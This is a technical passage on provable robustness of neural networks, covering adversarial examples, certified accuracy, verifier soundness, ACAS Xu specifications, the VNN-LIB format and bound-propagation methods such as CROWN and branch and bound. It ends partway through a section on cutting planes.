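# Provable robustness for deep learning: certification methods, open-source libraries and what the guarantees cover

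## What a robustness certificate says

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a neural network's output keeps a stated property for every input in a stated set. In the most studied case, the network classifies images, the set contains all slightly altered versions of one image, and the property is that the predicted class stays correct. Engineers want such guarantees for systems in which a single wrong answer could do serious harm, because testing covers only the inputs someone tried. "Certification" here means the mathematical proof, not a regulator's approval of a product.

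### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A neural network classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers x (for an image, the brightness of each pixel) and returns one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The network computes these scores through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights and constants. Work on certificates usually uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), as the non-linear function. It leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

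An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimization to find the smallest change to an image that makes the network choose a given wrong class. They succeeded on every image they tried, with changes that a person can hardly see. They also tested random noise on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Optimized changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The misclassified inputs sit in small pockets that random sampling rarely hits, so a network can do well on noisy test images and still fail against an attacker.

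Defences followed quickly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast way to generate adversarial examples and added them to the training data, a method known as adversarial training. According to *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, attackers moved to multi-step attacks, a new defence called defensive distillation countered those, and further attacks then broke distillation.

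However well a defence is engineered, testing it against known attacks shows only that those attacks fail. An attacker needs just one that works, and nobody can try them all. A greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels. If each pixel can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, about 10³⁷⁴. A certificate has to cover all of them, which requires a proof about the whole set.

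### The guarantee and its distance

Take an image x whose correct class is y, and a distance r, the radius. The network is robust at x if

f_y(x′) > f_i(x′) for every other class i and every x′ within distance r of x.

A robustness certificate proves that no altered image in a given set changes the network's answer. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), expresses this as a minimization problem. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and the network is robust if the smallest margin anywhere in the set is above zero. Finding the exact minimum takes a lot of computation, but a guaranteed lower bound above zero is enough. If the true minimum is 0.8, a method that can show only that it is at least 0.3 has still proved robustness. A cruder method that shows only that it is at least −0.5 has not, even though the network is robust. The main way to get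 such bounds is bound propagation, which computes them layer by layer.

A test image comes with a known true label y, but an input in operation usually does not. The certificate then guarantees that the network's predicted class stays the same for all nearby inputs, whether or not that class is correct. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines local robustness this way, requiring x and every nearby x′ to receive the same label.

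There are several ways to measure the distance between two images. The l∞ ("l-infinity") distance is the largest change to any one pixel. The l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

- Image A, (0.53, 0.16, 0.80), changes two pixels by 0.03 and 0.04. Its l∞ distance from x is 0.04 and its l2 distance is 0.05.
- Image B, (0.54, 0.24, 0.84), changes every pixel by 0.04. Its l∞ distance is again 0.04, but its l2 distance is about 0.069.
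- Image C, (0.50, 0.20, 0.85), changes one pixel by 0.05. Both distances are 0.05.

An l∞ certificate with radius 0.04 covers A and B but not C. An l2 certificate with radius 0.05 covers A and C but not B. The l∞ certificate covers a cube around x, and the l2 certificate covers a ball.

The l2 distance between two images can be much larger than the l∞ distance, and the possible gap grows with image size. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. The l∞ set of radius 8/255 (eight brightness steps out of 255) around it contains images at an l2 distance of up to about 1.74, some 55 times the l∞ radius. Readers therefore need to know which distance a radius uses to interpret it.

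### The three answers of a verifier

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to determine whether the property holds. It returns "proved", a counterexample (an allowed input for which the network breaks the property), or "unknown" if its bounds were too loose or it ran out of time. The standard file format encodes the property as the conditions for a counterexample, so tools print "unsat" for a proved property and "sat" for a broken one.

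A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. A guarantee requires soundness, because an unsound verifier can certify networks that are not robust. Incompleteness is less serious, because it only leaves some robust networks uncertified.

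The field's yearly competition scores tools according to the same priority. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer, so one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce the counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. There is no similarly quick way to check a claim of "proved".

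Some guarantees are deterministic and others hold with high probability. Randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, is the main source of high-probability guarantees. Under the definition Li and colleagues use, a probabilistic method's chance of certifying a non-robust input must be at most α, for instance 0.1%. This chance is over the method's own random draws, so an α of 0.1% does not mean that 99.9% of attacks fail. At that α, the expected number of false certificates across 10,000 test images is at most ten, and lower if some of the images are robust.

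### Counting accuracy

The table lists ten invented test images, all at the same fixed radius. The last column shows whether the model is actually robust on each image, which in practice nobody can fully know.

| Test images | Prediction on the unaltered image | Attacks tried | Verifier's answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | correct | all fail | proved | robust |
| 6 | correct | all fail | unknown | robust |
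| 7 | correct | all fail | unknown | not robust |
| 8 and 9 | correct | one succeeds | counterexample | not robust |
| 10 | wrong | none needed | none needed | already wrong |

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images the network classifies correctly, here nine of ten, or 90%. Empirical robustness is the share that survive the attacks tried, here images 1 to 7, or 70%. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, here images 1 to 5, or 50%. True robust accuracy is 60%, because image 6 is robust although the verifier did not prove it, and image 7 has an adversarial example that the attacks missed.

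The order of these figures is no accident of the example. If the verifier is sound, every image it certifies is robust, so the certified images are a subset of the truly robust ones and cannot outnumber them. Every truly robust image in turn survives every attack, since there is nothing for an attack to find. Certified accuracy approaches the truth from below and empirical robustness from above. (With a probabilistic method the lower limit holds only up to its error probability.)

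An input can have a counterexample that attacks fail to find. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to have planted counterexamples and to resist attack everywhere else. They discarded any planted counterexample that a stronger attack could find, which left 206. Someone who had only the attack results would wrongly conclude that all 206 inputs were robust.

Certified accuracy requires a network's prediction to be both correct and provably robust. A network that gives the same class for every input is perfectly robust at any radius, but its certified accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes is 10%. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) uses such a network to show that a network can be robust without being accurate.

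For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers so that their robustness could be proved, and ran α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ladner and colleagues report the accuracies and timeouts. The last column of the table gives the possible range of true robust accuracy, calculated from those figures. It is lowest if every timed-out image is breakable and highest if every one is robust.

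| Network and l∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible range of true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |

At radius 2/255, the narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the two networks' ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap, so the wider network may be more robust. Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier. The narrower network is still the better choice for someone who needs a guarantee, because only the proved cases are guaranteed.

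### History: from 2013 to the first verifiers

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in deep networks in December 2013, and Goodfellow and colleagues published their fast attack and adversarial training a year later. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella had already presented a program that proves properties of neural networks in 2010, but their approach could handle at most 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues describe two attempts from 2016 that got further, each with a restriction. Osbert Bastani's group used linear programming, but only in neighbourhoods so small that no ReLU switches between its two states. Xiaowei Huang's group replaced the neighbourhood with a finite set of points, so a proof held only if those points represented all the others. In 2017 Katz and colleagues removed both restrictions with Reluplex, a sound and complete procedure for ReLU networks. They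 applied it to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Earlier checks of the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

### How hard exact verification is

Katz and colleagues also proved that exact verification of ReLU networks (deciding whether any allowed input breaks the property) is NP-complete. This means that a proposed input is quick to check, but a fast general method for finding one would also solve a large family of hard problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

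The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with the three values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which equals 1 if at least one value is 1, and 0 if none is. The output adds up all n clauses, so it reaches n only if every clause holds. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would solve the puzzle quickly too.

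Network inputs are not limited to 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added an extra piece of network to keep inputs near those values, but it also admits one half. When every input is one half, each clause sums to 1.5 and passes. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired this gap and another in the proof, so the theorem stands. They also showed that the problem stays hard even with one hidden layer and a single output.

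In the worst case, the time needed for exact verification grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Each ReLU is either active or inactive. Once all the states are fixed, the network is linear and a standard solver can check it quickly, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

Real cases are often much easier than the worst case. Reluplex needed 52,080 case splits in total to prove one ACAS Xu property on 42 networks, because bounds on the neurons' values settle most ReLUs without a split. Running time still varies widely. Around one input point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness at radius 0.01 and about four hours at radius 0.1. It failed entirely on one of the ten ACAS Xu properties and timed out on four networks for another. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case.

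In the competition's main track, the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%. This rate doesn't predict how well a tool will do on a new network, because the participants voted on which benchmarks to include. On 60 cases from Kaulen's classifiers, which were chosen to over-represent difficult cases, the best tool settled 38.

Hard cases for exact verification do not all depend on finely tuned weights. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on average for every starting network, even after small random noise is added to each weight. The theorem concerns the worst starting network and leaves open how hard typical trained networks are. Difficulty also depends on the number of inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized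 Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that simple enumeration is essentially optimal for several basic verification problems, under another standard assumption. Its running time is exponential in the input dimension, which is five for ACAS Xu and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Incomplete verifiers are faster than complete ones but may certify a much smaller radius. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would. A fast verifier can therefore return "unknown" for a network that is robust well beyond the radius in question.

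## Writing down the property to be proved

A verifier proves the inequalities in its input file and nothing more, so a proof is worth only as much as its specification. Almost every specification consists of a set P of allowed inputs and a condition Q on the outputs. It holds if

f(x) satisfies Q for every x in P.

People choose P and Q, and a verifier cannot tell whether they wrote down what they meant.

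### ACAS Xu: from words to inequalities

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally looked up its turn advisories in a table of more than 2 GB. Katz and colleagues describe 45 networks that can replace the table and together take up less than 3 MB. The system uses seven quantities. Two of them, the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values), select one of the 5 × 9 = 45 networks. The other five are that network's inputs. The network scores five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

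In words, property 3 is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. As inequalities, it requires that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest for any input in these ranges:

| Input | Range in physical units | Range after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | −0.3036 to −0.2985 |
| Angle to the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | −0.0096 to 0.0096 |
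| Intruder's relative heading | 3.10 to π rad | 0.4933 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The last column is there because the benchmark's networks take rescaled inputs. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* lists the rescaling constants. A distance of 1,500 feet becomes (1,500 − 19,791.091) / 60,261, or about −0.3035. The table rounds each limit outward so that no allowed input is excluded. The MathWorks version of the networks also multiplies the output scores by −1, which makes the highest score the best. Anyone who reuses property 3 with that version has to reverse its output condition.

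The inequalities cover far fewer situations than the verbal description. Relative heading runs from −π to π, where π is exactly head-on, so the range from 3.10 to π covers intruders up to 2.4 degrees off head-on to one side. An intruder one degree off to the other side has a heading of about −3.12 and falls outside the property. The speeds and distances are just as restrictive. Two aircraft at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second meet in under a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time, so no advisory can do much if the two are at the same altitude.

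Katz and colleagues proved property 3 for 42 networks, but that property concerns a single run of a network, while a collision develops over many runs. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the aircraft they steer. They worked backwards from every state with less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation, looking for a path that began outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They still found cases in which the original networks steer the aircraft into a collision.

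A specification can also rule out acceptable behaviour. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples on 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. By contrast, a counterexample to property 8 confirmed a real disagreement with the lookup table, which was to be fixed by retraining. The verifier's output looks the same in both cases, so someone who knows the system has to decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

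### Kinds of specification

**Balls around test inputs.** A specification should cover the inputs that the network will receive in operation, but nobody has an exact definition of those for images. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that this is why specifications usually cover small regions around known data points instead. The proofs then give no guarantee for a new image outside these regions. A region can also hold some input values fixed. Ladner and colleagues report sets in which between 2 and 16 sensor readings vary by 5% to 40%, in a competition benchmark from Collins Aerospace for networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts.

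**Regions of operating conditions.** ACAS Xu's properties cover regions of this kind, as do Collins Aerospace's "if-then" properties, which require the estimated life to be in an expected range whenever the sensor readings are in given ranges. These regions can cover far more than the neighbourhoods of recorded data. They work best with a few inputs that have a physical meaning, because an engineer can then say what the output should be throughout the region. Related specifications describe a controller together with the physical system it controls, for instance to prove stability.

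**Geometric changes.** A ball describes rotations and shifts of an image poorly, because they move brightness values from one pixel to another. Suppose a black pixel (0) lies next to a white one (1). Shifting the image by half a pixel can turn the black pixel grey (0.5), so an l∞ ball around the original image must have a radius of at least 0.5 to contain the shifted one. Every ball of that radius also contains the uniformly grey image, so no classifier can be robust at that radius on images of two different classes.

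A better set uses the rotation angle as its variable. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) build such sets in *Certified geometric robustness*, aiming to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their open-source tool, Super-DeepG, computes the rotated image at a sample of angles. For each pixel, it fits one straight line that stays below the sampled values and another above them. The pixel's value might dip below the lower line between samples, so the tool also bounds how fast the gap between the value and that line can change. Suppose the gap is 0.02 at the middle of a one-degree interval and changes by at most 0.06 per degree. Half a degree away, it is at least 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, so lowering the line by 0.01 makes it valid for the whole interval.

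The set between the lines contains every rotated image and also some images that no rotation produces. A proof for the set therefore holds for all the rotations, but a counterexample may not be a rotated image. Splitting the range of angles into shorter intervals reduces this excess. Cohen and colleagues made the calculation up to 526 times faster than the earlier method, DeepG, which makes much finer splitting practical.

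MetaRoom, another competition benchmark, covers camera motion in indoor robotics. It projects images from a dense three-dimensional scan of a room while the camera moves slightly, and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. These limits form a box around the image, and the verifier has to prove that the predicted object (one of 20 classes) stays the same for every image in the box. When no formula describes a change to an image, a trained image generator can model it. The developers of the verifier Marabou joined a generator of sheared digits to a digit classifier and let the generator's inputs vary. The guarantee then covers only images that this generator can produce.

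**Boxes around sentence embeddings.** Sentences can't be changed by small numerical amounts as pixels can, so the safeNLP benchmark works with embeddings, which here are lists of 30 numbers that a language model computes from each sentence. The original sentences come from two datasets, one of questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and one of medical queries. Each sentence has variants made by altering characters and words, and by having a language model rephrase the whole sentence. For each original sentence, the specification requires a small classifier to give the same class to every point in the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the sentence's variants.

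The proof covers the classifier but not the step from sentence to embedding. The box may exclude a new paraphrase or include a sentence with a different meaning. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the distance between the problem as people understand it and the numbers the network receives.

**Relations between runs or networks.** Monotonicity is a property of two runs of one network. For example, an estimate of remaining life should not rise when a wear reading rises. A counterexample is a pair of inputs x and x′ that differ only in this reading, which is higher in x′, such that f(x′) > f(x). Equivalence compares two networks on the same input, such as a network and a version of it with compressed weights.

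Global robustness also compares two runs, but over all inputs. Katz and colleagues require that the scores for any two inputs within a distance δ differ by at most ε. Encoding both runs doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are no longer restricted to a small region. They could prove this property only for small networks. No classifier that predicts more than one class can assign the same class to every nearby pair, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Cullen and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by letting the classifier abstain near the boundary.

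### The file formats

Verifiers usually read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores a network's layers and weights in a form that different programs can load. VNN-LIB is a text format for conditions on the inputs and outputs. This is property 3 in version 2.0 of the format, without the opening line that gives the version:

```
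(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X real [1,5])
  (declare-output Y real [1,5]))
; allowed inputs
(assert (and (>= X[0,0] -0.3036) (<= X[0,0] -0.2985)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] -0.0096) (<= X[0,1] 0.0096)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,2] 0.4933) (<= X[0,2] 0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,3] 0.3) (<= X[0,3] 0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,4] 0.3) (<= X[0,4] 0.5)))
; clear of conflict, Y[0,0], has the lowest score
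(assert (and (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,2])
             (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,3]) (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,4])))
```

The last condition is the opposite of what the designers want, because the file describes a counterexample. An answer of "unsat" therefore proves the property.

Version 1.0 allowed only one network with one input list and one output list, and users worked around this by changing the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark for an aircraft taxiing controller in which the limits on the outputs depend on the inputs. Its creators added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, so that a condition on the outputs could refer to them. For properties of two networks, users merged both into one ONNX file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file is not the one deployed, and that a verifier cannot share bounds between the two networks.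 Version 1.0 also had no way to state which kind of arithmetic a proof should assume, and no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025. A file can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can set conditions on values inside a network. For monotonicity, a user declares the same network twice and marks the second declaration "equal-to" the first, which lets the verifier reuse its bounds. "Isomorphic-to" marks networks with the same structure but different weights. Each declaration also has a number type. "Float32" stands for the rounded arithmetic of an actual program, while "real", as in the file above, explicitly allows the verifier to calculate as if the network did not round. Roy and colleagues also defined the exact mathematical meaning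 of every query. That meaning still depends on ONNX, which has no formal definition. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, the ONNX documentation describes the convolution, a basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence.

The competition adopted version 2.0 quickly. In 2026, every benchmark in the main track had a 2.0 version, and four of the six in the extended track existed only in 2.0, including monotonicity and equivalence properties for ACAS Xu. Authors still have to negate their properties by hand and need a separate query for each data point. Two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, address this by letting users write "robust on every image in this dataset" once and then generating the individual queries.

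### Converting between distances

For a change d to an image of n numbers, the l∞ and l2 sizes satisfy

max |dᵢ| ≤ √(d₁² + … + dₙ²) ≤ √n · max |dᵢ|.

The right-hand side is reached when every number changes by the same amount. An l2 certificate of radius r therefore guarantees an l∞ radius of only r/√n. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, n is 3,072, and an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009, or 2.3/255. The guarantee shrinks as images grow:

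| Image | Numbers per image | l∞ radius guaranteed by an l2 radius of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 4.6/255 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 2.3/255 |
| 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 1.2/255 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.33/255 |

In the last row, the l∞ radius is a third of one brightness step, so it covers no altered 8-bit image. The l2 certificate itself still covers many altered images, including one with a single value changed by 127 steps. In the other direction, an l∞ certificate of radius r guarantees an l2 radius of exactly r, because the l2 ball of radius r fits inside the l∞ cube. An l∞ radius of 8/255 thus gives an l2 radius of about 0.03. Comparing an l2 method with an l∞ method by converting one result to the other's distance will make the converted method look weak, whichever it is.

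### Choosing a radius

The radius should reflect how much the sensor's noise, the lighting or an attacker can change the input in the application. Published radii are often chosen in other ways. For example, the radii in a competition benchmark on power grids were set by testing whether a simple attack found adversarial examples easily, and by the benchmark's own description, its perturbations do not exactly match physical laws. This method produces useful test problems, but it doesn't justify using the same radius for a real grid.

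A single radius can also mean very different things for different input variables. In ACAS Xu's rescaled units, a radius of 0.01 is about 600 feet of distance, 3.6 degrees of angle and 11 or 12 feet per second of speed. An engineer with a precise speed sensor and a poor distance sensor would do better with a separate limit for each variable. The achievable radius also varies from one input point to another. Katz and colleagues tested five points on one ACAS Xu network. Three were robust at radius 0.1, while the other two had counterexamples at 0.05 and none at 0.025. They conclude that acceptable thresholds have to be set separately for each point.

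The data limit how large the radius can be. If two inputs with different right answers are a distance D apart, their balls overlap once the radius reaches D/2, and no classifier can then be robust and correct on both inputs. Accuracy usually drops well before that. For example, Konstantin Kaulen's CIFAR-10 networks for radius 8/255 misclassify far more unaltered images than his networks for 2/255.

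### Common mistakes

The set of inputs that a proof covers can be too small to matter in practice. MetaRoom's radii include camera shifts of 0.00001 metres, about a tenth of the width of a human hair, and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. Any moving robot shakes its camera by more than that, so a proof at these radii is of almost no use to a robot's builder, although the benchmark is a fair test of verifiers.

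A set can also contain inputs with different correct answers. The best ACAS Xu advisory changes from one region of the sky to the next, so a ball that crosses a boundary between regions contains situations that require different turns. The verifier will correctly report that the network's answer changes inside the ball, even though the network is right to change it. Retraining the network to give one answer throughout the ball would make its advice wrong on one side of the boundary.

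The most dangerous mistake is to write a property that is trivially true, because the result looks like success. With ten classes, a classifier fails if any of the nine wrong classes scores higher than the right one, so the file must join the nine comparisons with "or". Joining them with "and" describes inputs for which all nine score higher than the right class. Such inputs may well not exist, and the verifier then prints "unsat" even if the network is easy to fool. Swapping a lower and an upper limit leaves no allowed inputs, which makes any property true. A simple precaution is to delete the output condition and run the verifier again. It must now print "sat", and the input it returns should look like one the property was meant to cover.

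That test does not catch a property that is true but irrelevant. ACAS Xu's property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow. The system acts on whichever score is lowest, so a limit on one score does not determine the advisory. Reluplex took more than four days of computing time to prove property 1 on 41 networks, but none of those proofs shows whether the system would tell the aircraft to turn.

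## Proving a property by bounding the network's outputs

Most current verifiers try to prove a property by computing a guaranteed lower bound on a quantity that has to stay positive, such as a classifier's margin. If the bound is not above zero, the verifier tightens it or divides the problem into cases. A network with two neurons is enough to follow the steps by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂,

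where x₁ and x₂ can each take any value from −1 to 1. The property is that y is positive. It is true, because the smallest value of y is 0.5, for instance at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. For a weighted sum, the lower limit uses the lower limits of the terms with positive weights and the upper limits of those with negative weights. Applying the ReLU to both limits of the sum gives the limits on the ReLU's output. In the example, both sums lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between −1.5 and 2.5. The lower limit on y is negative, so these limits don't prove the property.

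Reaching −1.5 would require x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ to both equal 2, and therefore x₁ = 2. Interval bounds miss this because they treat the two sums as independent. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, interval bounds need only four matrix-vector products per layer, so they are fast enough to run even on networks for ImageNet, a dataset of large photographs. The bounds are too loose to prove anything about ordinary networks of that size, but they can work well on networks trained using them. Newer tools still use intervals as a first pass. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a bound calculator that uses them to find the ReLUs whose input cannot change sign, since these need no approximation.

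### Linear bounds

Huan Zhang's group published CROWN in 2018, and Gagandeep Singh's group published the equivalent DeepPoly analysis in 2019. Both methods bound each neuron's value by linear functions of the inputs, which preserves the relationship between neurons that share inputs.

Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is undecided, because z can have either sign, and two lines enclose it:

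αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1, and

h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1.

Adding these cancels x₂ and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. It follows that y ≥ 0.5 − x₁, which is at least −0.5. This lower bound is 1 higher than the interval bound but still negative.

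In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. To find a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. It then substitutes the weighted sums of the previous layer and repeats both steps until the bound is a linear function of the network's inputs. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to find, because each input is set to one end of its range.

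The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must first compute these limits for every undecided neuron. Running the same backward pass from each of those neurons gives the tightest limits. A pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

The lower line has a free slope α. The original CROWN sets it by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN, from 2021, searches for the slopes that give the best final bound. Suppose that the aim in the example is to prove y < 3. An upper bound on y requires lower bounds on h₁ and h₂, so the slopes matter:

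- With both slopes at 1, y ≤ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2.5 − 2x₁, which can be as high as 4.5.
- With both slopes at 0, y ≤ 2.5, which is exact and proves the property.

α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient steps. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without making the result unsound. LeCates and Wu keep separate slopes for the lower and upper bounds, since the best choice can differ. For the original property, y > 0, the slopes make no difference, because h₁ and h₂ both have negative weights and the calculation uses only their upper lines. Proving it takes a different method.

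### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides a problem into cases and bounds each one. A natural division is by the sign of an undecided ReLU's input, since the ReLU is exactly linear once the sign is fixed. In the example, a first split on x₁ + x₂ proves one case and leaves the other open. A second split finishes the proof:

| Case | Lower bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 ≥ 0.5 | proved |
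| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≥ −0.5 | split on x₁ − x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5 | proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x₁ ≥ 0.5 | proved |

The proof needs three final cases instead of all four sign combinations, because the first case holds whatever the sign of x₁ − x₂. On real networks, closing cases early like this keeps their number far below the worst case.

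A split also adds a condition on the inputs, which the linear bounds do not take into account. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on networks that control physical systems, gives this as the reason simple splits on neurons may not tighten the bounds. In the example, if both sums are at least 0, then y = 2.5 − 2x₁, which gives an upper bound of 4.5 at x₁ = −1. This is looser than the bound of 2.5 found without a split. But x₁ cannot be negative in this case, since the two sums add up to 2x₁.

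β-CROWN, also from 2021, puts the conditions back by adding each of them to the bound with a multiplier β of at least 0:

y ≤ 2.5 − 2x₁ + β₁(x₁ + x₂) + β₂(x₁ − x₂).

This is valid because neither bracket can be negative in this case. With both multipliers at 1, the inputs cancel and the bound returns to 2.5. The verifier improves the multipliers and slopes together by gradient steps, without solving a linear program for each case, so it can bound thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

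When a network has only a few inputs, the verifier can split the input set instead. A common rule, which Li, Zhong and colleagues describe, is to multiply the absolute value of each input's coefficient in the linear bound by the width of that input's range, then halve the range with the largest product. In the example the bound is 0.5 − x₁, so the verifier splits on x₁. This proves the property for x₁ ≤ 0, but the other half has a bound of −0.17 and needs one more split. Splitting on x₂ first would give both halves a bound of −0.17.

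The order in which a verifier examines the cases matters if the property is false, because a single counterexample ends the search. Verifiers usually run an attack before they start the proof. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) also ranks the open cases by how likely they are to contain a counterexample, based on how far a case's bound lies below zero and how many splits led to it. On 690 problems, the paper reports speed-ups of up to 25 times for MNIST handwritten digits and up to 80 times for CIFAR-10. The gains come mainly on false properties, since a proof has to close every case regardless of order.

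### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every real output of the network satisfies but some points allowed by the relaxation do not. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for instance, both sums equal 1, and the upper lines allow h₁ = h₂ = 1.5. The actual values are 1 and 1. A constraint on both neurons together removes the error:

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.

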